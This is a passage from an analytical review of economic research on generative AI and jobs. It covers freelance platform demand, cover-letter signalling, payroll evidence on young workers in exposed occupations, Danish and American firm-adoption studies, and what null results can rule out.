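where a is the most that any client would pay for a unit of work and c is what it costs a freelancer to do it. AI lowers c because freelancers work faster, but it also lowers a because clients can do more of the work themselves. Suppose a is 100 and c is 40. An early model lowers c to 30 and a to 95, so the gap between them grows from 60 to 65 and freelancers sell more. A later model lowers c to 25 and a to 75, which shrinks the gap to 50. The inflection point comes when a starts to fall faster than c, and from then on each improvement in AI hurts freelancers.

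Qiao and colleagues tested this in 13 fields, using the releases of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Freelancers gained after both releases in some fields, lost after both in others, and gained and then lost in others. The theory predicts that freelancers in no field would lose and then gain, and none did. But GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so a loss that seems to come from GPT-4 could be a delayed effect of the first release.

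The result for web developers is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in software posts, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that demand fell about as much in programming as in other exposed work. Fewer developers sharing the remaining contracts can't fully explain the result, because Qiao and colleagues report that the total volume of work rose in fields where freelancers gained. The platforms may have different clients. It is therefore uncertain whether early ChatGPT reduced freelance programming, but all of these studies that cover writing or translation find a decline there.

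### Why the estimates differ in size

| Study | Outcome | Comparison group | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hui and colleagues | Contracts and earnings per freelancer | Less affected occupations | −2% and −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Data entry, video, audio | −21% |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Posts, bids, value of contracts | Markets further from ChatGPT's abilities | −22.1%, −16.8%, −31.5% |

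Much of the difference between 2% and 21% comes from the statistical problem with the first figure. The two studies also measure different things. Demirci and colleagues note that as few as 25% of posts lead to a contract. If 21 of every 100 posts disappear but none of them would have been filled, posts fall by 21% and freelancers lose no contracts. The value of contracts can also fall by more than the number of posts, if prices drop or clients fill fewer of the remaining posts. Finally, Hui and colleagues had only five months of data after ChatGPT's release, and the decline they found was still growing.

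### Image generators

Image models provide a second test because they came out earlier and affect different workers. Hui and colleagues repeated their analysis for designers, image editors and artists, using April 2022 as the cutoff, and found similar losses. Demirci and colleagues used July 2022 and found 17% fewer posts for graphic design and 3D modeling. The drop was 13% when they only included data up to ChatGPT's release.

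But Liu, Xu and colleagues found no significant effect from image generators, and suggested that the models of the time were too specialized to matter much. The estimated effect on 3D modeling also disappears under one of the newer estimators that Demirci and colleagues tried. The evidence that image generators reduced freelance work is therefore weaker than the evidence that ChatGPT reduced freelance writing work.

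### Cover letters as a hiring signal

AI also changes how clients choose between freelancers. In April 2023 Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a cover letter for a job post. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, and clients could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compare workers with and without access, using 5 million cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs.

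Access raised the chance that a client would contact an applicant by 0.43 percentage points. Many eligible workers did not use the tool on a given application, so this implies a gain of 3.56 points when they did, about half the usual rate of 7%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect faded after two months. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about how GPT-4 affected each group.

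Before the tool, a letter tailored to the job was a sign of a promising applicant. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting an offer by 79%. Clients relied slightly more on review scores, which are harder to fake but which newcomers lack.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires. Applicants compete for the same jobs, so an AI-written letter that helps one applicant can hurt another in the comparison group, a clear case of a spillover. Each worker could benefit from access to the tool even if it creates no additional work.

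### Price and worker profiles

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, follow 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, a much longer period than the early studies covered. In translation, the most exposed field, contracts per freelancer fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work after ChatGPT's release, and by 9.6% in the last year of data. These figures probably understate the fall, because they use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, and more than half of the quarterly counts are zero.

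Siddiq and Zhang mainly study what makes clients choose one freelancer over another. For each quarter, they predict a freelancer's contracts from four sets of information: self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. They calculate how much each set adds to the prediction, averaged over all the ways of combining it with the others. In the work most exposed to AI, the contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by a combined 7.8%, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%. They conclude that AI is turning freelance labor into a commodity, which clients buy mainly on price.

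The main test doesn't quite show this. A translator's profile identifies them as a translator, so when demand for translation falls, such profiles predict fewer contracts. The profile's contribution to the prediction would then fall even if clients read profiles as carefully as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that total contributions must fall when demand does. Two other results are more convincing: the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank more in exposed work, and contracts moved toward cheaper freelancers. However, the hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so some of the cheaper freelancers may have kept getting work because they had cut their rates.

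Interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh suggest why prices might matter more (*Using the Tool That Replaces You*, 2026). Clients use the same tools and know how quickly a freelancer can now work, so they expect to pay for the shorter time. A freelancer who becomes twice as fast may earn no more per hour than before.

### AI agents

No causal study seems to have isolated the effect of AI agents on freelance work. Siddiq and Zhang's data extend into the period when agents became common, and the decline grew over time. But the data can't separate the effect of agents from the effects of better chatbots or of clients slowly learning to use the older ones. Chin and colleagues treat 2023–2025 as a baseline for measuring the later effect of agents.

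Even in that baseline period, the link between AI use and freelance demand was weak. Chin and colleagues compared how common each of 63 kinds of work was in ChatGPT conversations with how its share of Upwork posts changed. For 43 of them, the pattern fit substitution, meaning that work common in ChatGPT lost share or work rare in ChatGPT gained it. If each kind had a 50% chance of fitting, about 32 would. Posts for content writing, one of ChatGPT's main uses, fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

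### Clients who leave the platform

A client who stops posting jobs on a platform may still be hiring, either by directly paying a freelancer they already know or by taking on an employee. This biases the comparison only if clients who buy writing move their hiring off the platform more than clients who buy other work, and none of the platform studies can measure whether they do. Hui and colleagues cite evidence from before ChatGPT that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes.

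Stevens instead looks at what clients spend, using records from Ramp, the expense-management company that employs Stevens. More than half of the firms that bought work on freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers also increased their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic the most. Among these firms, each dollar cut from freelance platforms was associated with only 3 cents more spending on AI.

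Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and many of them would have finished their projects by 2025 in any case. The heaviest buyers also had the most spending to cut, and their spending was already declining before ChatGPT's release. The results therefore don't show that AI did a dollar's worth of work for 3 cents. The study would be more informative if it reported how many firms that bought freelance work in an earlier year had stopped three years later.

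### Freelancers who change fields

Freelancers can also move into the comparison group. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that freelancers who had mostly bid on exposed work shifted toward programming after ChatGPT's release, especially if they had high ratings. Programming is itself mostly exposed work, so this shift has little effect on the comparison group, but a writer who takes up video editing does affect it.

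In a hypothetical example, writers and video editors each have 1,000 contracts. ChatGPT reduces writing contracts to 800. Some writers start editing videos and charge less than the existing editors, so clients buy 1,050 video contracts. The former writers win 100 of these, and the original editors keep 950.

| How the researcher counts contracts | Writing | Video editing | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
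| By type of work | 1,000 → 800 (−20%) | 1,000 → 1,050 (+5%) | −25 |
| By the freelancer's original field | 1,000 → 900 (−10%) | 1,000 → 950 (−5%) | −5 |

Writing lost 20% of its contracts, but counting by type of work gives a gap of 25 points. Writers who move into editing inflate this gap by adding contracts to the comparison group. Counting by freelancers' original field gives a gap of only 5 points, because the writers recover some of their losses at the editors' expense. Neither gap measures the aggregate effect, which is a 7.5% loss of contracts across all freelancers.

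The bias is probably largest in studies of bids, because a freelancer who bids on a video job instead of a writing job lowers one total and raises the other. It should be smaller in studies of job posts, because clients write those, and freelancers who change fields affect them only through prices and quality.

### The slump after the pandemic

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt whether AI caused the decline in exposed work. The end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates would distort the comparison if they reduced demand for software work more than for data entry, as might happen if start-ups cut their spending on freelancers. Demirci and colleagues excluded blockchain and cryptocurrency work for this reason.

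Liu, Xu and colleagues ran a placebo test with ChatGPT's release date moved a year earlier and found no effect. This makes an ordinary year-end dip an unlikely explanation, but does little to rule out other shocks in late 2022. Their analysis of exposed markets alone is more useful for that, although it has no comparison group. Posts dropped by about 10% as soon as ChatGPT came out and then kept falling. Interest rates had been rising since March, so ChatGPT explains the sudden drop more easily than they do.

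The pattern across fields also points to AI. Demirci and colleagues found that freelance writing fell more than software. If interest rates were the main cause, software should probably have fallen more, because start-ups and technology firms buy so much of it. ChatGPT therefore probably caused a substantial part of the fall in writing, while the slump could explain more of the fall in software.

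### How a contract differs from a job

A freelance contract often covers one task, whereas a job combines many. Brookings gives the examples of answering emails, attending meetings, managing people and dealing with clients. Suppose a company's marketing assistant spends one day a week writing blog posts, and AI reduces this to an hour. The company will probably give the assistant other work. A freelancer whose only contract was to write those posts loses that income.

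If a salaried assistant uses ChatGPT to write posts that the company used to buy on Upwork, freelance demand falls while the company employs as many people as before. If the extra work makes the assistant's position more secure, AI could reduce freelancing while supporting salaried employment. A fall in freelance contracts therefore doesn't show whether AI increases or reduces salaried employment, which researchers have to measure in payroll records.

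Most people on these platforms also don't freelance there full-time. Average earnings in Hui and colleagues' sample were $171 a month, and some of those who lost contracts may have worked more elsewhere. But others depend on the platforms. Liu, Xu and colleagues estimate that freelancers with previous earnings who stayed in exposed work lost about 21% of their platform income, or roughly $1,230 a year. About 92% of freelancers on that platform come from developing economies, where this is a large sum. Many of their clients are presumably in richer countries, whose employment statistics would not record the loss.

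## National payroll and tax records

Most people work for an employer rather than on a freelance platform, so economists studying AI's effect on ordinary jobs need records of who is on the payroll. They can sort occupations by exposure to AI and check whether the more exposed ones have fallen behind the others since ChatGPT's release, or they can compare workers and firms that have adopted AI with similar ones that haven't.

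### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known comparison of occupations. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026.

The researchers divide occupations into five groups by an exposure score. A task counts fully if GPT-4 alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half if GPT-4 would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three that count fully and four that count as half, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

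They find no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and it rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception:

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
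| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was at 89% of its 2022 level. It would have reached 110% if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers, so the shortfall was 19% (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% effect is relative to less exposed jobs, and growth in those jobs accounts for about half of it. Some young people who would have become programmers or customer service agents may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which would widen the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%.

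The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find a similar pattern in US survey data, where the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption. Base pay at the ADP firms shows little difference by exposure, but this measure excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

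A drop in hiring could mean that AI is taking over entry-level work, but it could also reflect an ordinary slowdown. When a firm stops recruiting, its youngest age group shrinks first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect exposed occupations more, because more of their workers have degrees and start work at 22 or later. But they report that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

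Earlier versions of the study emphasized a relative decline of 13%, later 16%, from a regression that compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm. The researchers now prefer the simple gap because it needs no modeling choices. The within-firm results still show a relative decline, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the gap did when the researchers improved their data processing. This somewhat weakens the case that AI caused the decline, because comparing workers within a firm is the best protection against shocks that hit some firms harder than others.

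### Earlier trends, education and other surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their work "does not estimate a causal impact of AI". They give three main reasons for caution.

Young people's employment in the most and least exposed occupations did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The researchers reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, returning the gap to its old level by November 2022. A return to normal would not explain the further 17-point fall.

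This is a good argument against a simple rebound. But the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged more than 5 points a year between mid-2020 and late 2022, and slightly less than 5 points a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would therefore account for the whole later decline without any effect from AI. Yet it is hard to see why the end of a boom would keep reducing employment for years after the boom had been reversed, so neither baseline is obviously right.

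The second concern is education. The researchers estimate how much worse young people's employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, then control for other characteristics of the occupations:

| Control | Gap for ages 22–25 (points) | Significant at the 5% level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2 | Yes |
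| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | No |
| All three | −8.0 | No |

Controlling for education halves the estimate. If graduate jobs were doing badly for a reason other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, the control removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't be used to tell which is true, because graduates are a minority in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are no unexposed graduate occupations to compare with.

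Controlling for interest rates barely changes the results, but this does not fully answer Iscenko and Curto Millet, because the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

The third concern is that other data show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, employment of the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, which is not a significant difference. ADP's figure for the same period is 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed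 young workers did much better than others according to the survey but slightly worse at ADP's clients. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms. In that case the payroll data would overstate the national loss.

The most direct evidence that AI affects employment comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment fell by about 10% more in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. They find no such decline in occupations where people mostly work with Claude. An interest-rate shock would not obviously produce this pattern, but occupations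 with easily delegated tasks probably differ from others in more than their use of AI.

Fixed exposure scores are also limited because employers can change what a job involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* scores the tasks in 9.4 million US job ads and shows that average exposure fell during 2023, then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39% from changes in tasks within the same kinds of job. An employer may keep a junior analyst's job by replacing report-writing with client meetings, but a study that uses a fixed score would still count the job as highly exposed.

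### Similar declines after 2001 and 2008

If young workers in the same industries also fell behind before chatbots existed, the recent pattern is less distinctive. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, test this with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, US government statistics on employment by industry, state and age. They compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and in all others. The relative decline is

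$$(\text{young}_{\text{exposed}} - \text{young}_{\text{other}}) - (\text{older}_{\text{exposed}} - \text{older}_{\text{other}})$$

where each term is the change in the logarithm of employment. Converted to percentages, the results for the 21 states with data for all three periods are:

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
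| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline for young workers | −15% | −18% | −16% |

Chatbots can't have caused the earlier declines. Young people in these industries seem to suffer more than others whenever hiring is weak, so a relative decline of 16% is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

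The comparison doesn't rule out AI either. The earlier declines came during recessions and their aftermath, when employment of older workers was falling too. This time, employment of older workers rose slightly in exposed industries. In periods between 2004 and 2019 that didn't include the 2007–2009 recession, the same measure mostly stayed between −8% and +9%, so the recent figure is unusual for a time without a general downturn. Either AI or a slump limited to office work could explain it.

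Meng and Chen also check whether the decline tracks AI exposure or just the kind of industry. They almost never get a gap as large as the real one when they shuffle exposure scores at random among all industries, but they get one about 12% of the time when they shuffle the scores only within broad sectors, such as finance. Much of the pattern could therefore reflect which sectors did badly.

Their results from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, are less stable. Compared with the first ten months of 2022, young people's relative employment in exposed occupations was only 2% lower in the period up to June 2025, but about 12% lower from July 2025 to September 2026. The survey is so small that it would often miss a decline of less than about 11%. The 12% estimate also shrinks to 2% when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

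*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to examine the timing of changes in employment. In the fifth of industry-and-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after adjustment for other factors. It was stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appears in most sectors. Hiring dropped immediately, and this caused most of the decline in employment. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had fallen.

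Tucker also examines interest rates. On average, exposed industries had not responded more strongly than others to past monetary policy surprises. But *You're (not) Hired* (2026) attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025 (about 3 of the 12 points) to such surprises. Tucker finds no evidence that the surprises explain the sudden fall in hiring.

AI use doesn't easily explain such a fast fall, though, because hardly any firm could have reorganized its work around ChatGPT within weeks. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or many may have cut back in late 2022 for other reasons. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends in exposed industries had shifted around the start of the pandemic, which supports the second possibility.

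### Adopters in Danish registers

If AI caused the decline in entry-level jobs, the decline should be larger at firms that use AI. ADP removes the names of its client firms, so researchers can't link its payrolls to data on AI adoption. In Denmark, researchers can link adoption surveys to government records of every job in the country.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly tax-based records of their earnings, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

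The researchers compared changes since November 2022 and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. They can rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement did earn about 9% more than workers of the same age, sex, experience and occupation who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more than that same group. But these gaps were just as large before ChatGPT came out.

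The result is the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. In line with this result, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI's work or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI.

Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into better-paid work. By December 2024 these changes amounted to about 4% of a full-time job per user. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people do work they have little experience in. But people who had just changed occupation also had more reason to ask a chatbot for help, and many of them had changed before the survey took place.

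### Encouragement by employers

Workers who choose to use AI probably differ from those who don't. An ambitious accountant who learns to use ChatGPT and wins a promotion might have won it anyway. When an employer encourages everyone to use chatbots, the policy also reaches less ambitious accountants. Comparing workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't therefore removes much of the self-selection among workers.

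Workers also used chatbots more where employers encouraged it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers only encouraged their use, the shares were 76% and 18%. Where employers also provided their own chatbot and training, the shares were 93% and 28%.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore repeat the earnings analysis using only the variation in chatbot use that comes from employers' policies, in effect treating encouragement as an instrumental variable. They again find no effect on earnings. Policies differed widely between similar workplaces. Firms' observable traits, including age, size and productivity, explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation.

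Still, nobody assigned the policies at random. Firms that encourage chatbots are somewhat younger, more productive and more often private. Traits that don't appear in the records, such as good management or a full order book, could affect both their AI policy and their hiring. A firm that promotes chatbots may also reorganize its teams or raise its performance targets at the same time, and those changes could affect pay regardless of AI use. The parallel trends before 2022 make such problems less likely, but they can't rule out that some firms adopted AI because they expected changes that had not happened yet.

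Encouraging chatbot use had no detectable effect on a workplace's total hours, and effects above 2% can be ruled out. As in the United States, early-career employment in Denmark has fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. The early-career share of workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from around 8%, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Even at the edge of the margin of error, encouragement would have lowered the share by a third of a percentage point at the 43% of workplaces that had such a policy, which would explain only 0.14 of the 0.6 points.

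### American firms that hire AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about junior jobs at American firms. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, they track more than 280,000 firms through the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for an "integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7% of firms in the data but 16% of employment.

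Junior employment followed the same trend at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The decline in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring, as in the payroll data. Junior separations also fell.

The May 2026 version of the study adds several checks. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare junior with senior workers in the same firm and quarter, which controls for anything that affects both groups equally, and still find a fall of about 9%. The decline is concentrated in occupations exposed to AI. Tasks that AI can do have also become rarer in adopters' ads for junior jobs, but not in their ads for senior ones.

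These checks are impressive, but they don't adequately account for a hiring freeze. A firm that stops recruiting for any reason loses juniors first, so comparing them with seniors in the same firm would show a decline even without AI. The researchers find no evidence that junior employment at adopters reacts more strongly to surprise changes in interest rates, but a freeze could have other causes, such as excessive hiring during the pandemic by the same firms that later became interested in AI.

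The main comparison treats a firm as an adopter from the start of 2023 even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2024, so some of the early decline must have come before the firms' measured adoption. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead line firms up by the date of their first such ad, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after the ad and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This version is more convincing because the firms adopted at different times, and an economy-wide shock would not consistently coincide with each firm's adoption.

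### Why comparisons of adopters can mislead

In *AI and Labor Around the World*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) identify four problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize them as selection into adoption, poor measurement, anticipation and economy-wide effects. All four apply to both the Danish and the American study.

Selection can bias the result in either direction. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that successful firms can better afford AI, and that some firms adopt it because they expect demand to rise, so their growth can hide any jobs that AI replaces. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, notes that labor shortages can lead firms to invest in AI. If a firm buys AI because it can't find junior staff, AI will wrongly appear to have made it stop hiring.

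Misclassifying which firms use AI usually makes its effect look smaller. Suppose AI reduces junior employment by 10% at firms that use it. If 80% of the firms a researcher labels adopters use it, and so do 30% of those labeled non-adopters, junior employment falls by 8% in the first group and 3% in the second. The difference is 5 points, half the true effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that identifying adopters by their job ads for AI integrators misses firms whose employees quietly use ChatGPT. In Denmark, 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them.

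Anticipation means firms act on what they expect AI to do. If all law firms stop recruiting trainees because they expect AI to draft contracts in two years, trainee jobs disappear at adopters and non-adopters alike. Comparing the two groups then shows no effect, even though expectations about AI caused the whole decline. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger think expectations may explain why the decline they found in the United States began so soon. If firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the missing junior jobs could come back.

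The comparison misses economy-wide effects, including spillovers to firms that haven't adopted AI, as comparisons between regions also do. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers must be small in Denmark, because adopters can affect other firms only by changing their own employment or pay, and neither changed. Their argument is reasonable for competition between employers, but it leaves out customers. When a shop owner writes an advertisement with ChatGPT instead of paying a marketing agency, the agency loses work whether or not it uses AI itself.

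In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues link surveys of firms' AI use from 2022 and 2023 to W-2 forms, on which American employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax authorities. They find that exposed workers gained relative to others. Tax forms measure pay more reliably than LinkedIn profiles measure employment, but the firms still chose whether to adopt AI.

### Where the American and Danish findings clash

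Early-career jobs have declined in occupations exposed to AI in both countries, so their occupation data agree fairly well. The evidence conflicts on whether firms that adopt AI are responsible for the decline.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country and records | Denmark, government registers | United States, LinkedIn profiles |
| Adopter | Workplace that encourages chatbot use | Firm that has advertised for an AI integrator |
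| Share that adopted | 43% of workplaces with exposed occupations | 3.7% of firms |
| End of data | December 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Effect on young or junior workers | No change in their share of employment | Employment about 9% lower |

The margin of error is too small to explain the difference. If 8% of a workplace's staff are early-career and their number falls by 9% while nothing else changes, their share drops to about 7.3%. That fall of 0.7 points is twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates.

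The most likely explanation is that the studies define adoption differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. If one in ten of the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had gone as far as the American integrators and lost 9% of its juniors, the average loss across all the encouraging workplaces would be 0.9%. That would lower the early-career share by less than a tenth of a point, too little to detect in the Danish data. However, Humlum and Vestergaard find no decline even where employers combined encouragement with their own chatbot and training, although that package may still fall short of what the American firms did.

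Selection could also explain the conflict. The American adopters are a small group of mostly large firms, which may have had their own reasons to stop hiring juniors after 2022. In Denmark, 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so unusual firms have less influence on the average. The studies also measure different outcomes. The Danish study classifies workers as early-career, while the American one uses an algorithm to infer seniority from each position. A 40-year-old who takes a junior post after changing careers could count in the American study but not in the Danish one.

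Employment law is a less likely explanation. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, according to Humlum and Vestergaard, and the Danish results are no different in occupations where employers set pay individually. The data also cover a similar length of time. A direct test would apply both definitions of adoption to the same firms, for example by searching Danish job ads for AI integrators and then checking the registers to see what happened to junior staff at those firms.

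## What a finding of no effect rules out

A null result is an estimate that researchers can't distinguish from zero. It can mean that AI has hardly affected employment, or that the data are too noisy to tell, and the margin of error shows which. The Danish null result is informative because its margin of error rules out average effects larger than 2%. The main American null results have much wider margins.

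Suppose AI saves 2% of all work hours and employers cut as many jobs as that allows, so employment falls by about 2%. A study that estimates an effect of zero, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points either way, can't rule out that fall, because its range runs from −4% to +4%. With a margin of 1 point, the same estimate would rule it out.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With a 4-point margin, the chance of detecting a 2% fall is about one in six. Raising it to 80% would require a margin of about 1.4 points. Margins usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about eight times as much data.

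Comparing employment across occupations can show only the effect of differences in time saved, and those differences are smaller than the total time saved. If AI saves 3% of hours in exposed occupations and 1% in the others, employment falls by only 2 percentage points more in the exposed group, even if every saved hour becomes a job cut.

### Null results from the Current Population Survey

The best-known American null result comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center that regularly checks the Current Population Survey for effects of AI on jobs. Its researchers look at the mix of occupations because large-scale automation by AI would shrink the share of workers in exposed jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, an article by members of the team, reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady for 33 months after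 ChatGPT's release. Exposure did not rise among the unemployed either. The occupational mix changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT.

A 2026 follow-up that allowed for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations also found no relationship with total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 14, 2026 update still found no link between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The researchers say their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house.

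Chandar (2025) writes in *AI and Labor Markets* that four studies of the same survey, including one of Chandar's own, show at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs. In another of the four, Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the think tank EIG (2025) found that unemployment had risen faster among the least exposed workers than among the most exposed. Chandar adds that the survey is too small to provide strong evidence about young workers.

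These findings of no effect are compatible with a loss of jobs for young people. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* uses the survey to study workers aged 20 to 24. The share employed in highly exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone who accounts for that decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

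### Observed exposure and unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published another null result in March 2026, using a score they call observed exposure. They start with tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast. A task counts as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Computer programmers score 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

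The economists compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers whose exposure score is zero. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the other group's. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3%, so they would notice if it doubled but could miss a rise to 3.5%. They did find that the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

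Unemployment is also a poor measure of lost jobs. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) show this with a simple model in which 1,000 jobs disappear every month for three years. A quarter of the people affected become unemployed, and each month 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking. The number unemployed settles at about 250 ÷ 0.45 = 556, although 36,000 jobs have gone. Atkinson and Yamco point out that unemployment figures for each occupation also miss people who never got a job in it, because the survey records an unemployed person's last occupation. A computer science graduate who never gets a programming job, for example, doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

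### From saved hours to lost jobs

Employment avoids these problems, so Meng and Chen mainly ask which effects the null results for employment rule out. Their benchmark is what they call full conversion, the case in the opening example where every hour that AI saves becomes lower employment.

In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1–6.3% of their working hours. They reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of their hours, or about 0.35 hours for each hour of use.

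Meng and Chen then divide the AI hours among occupations in proportion to observed exposure, so that an occupation with twice the score uses AI for twice the share of its time. They assume that

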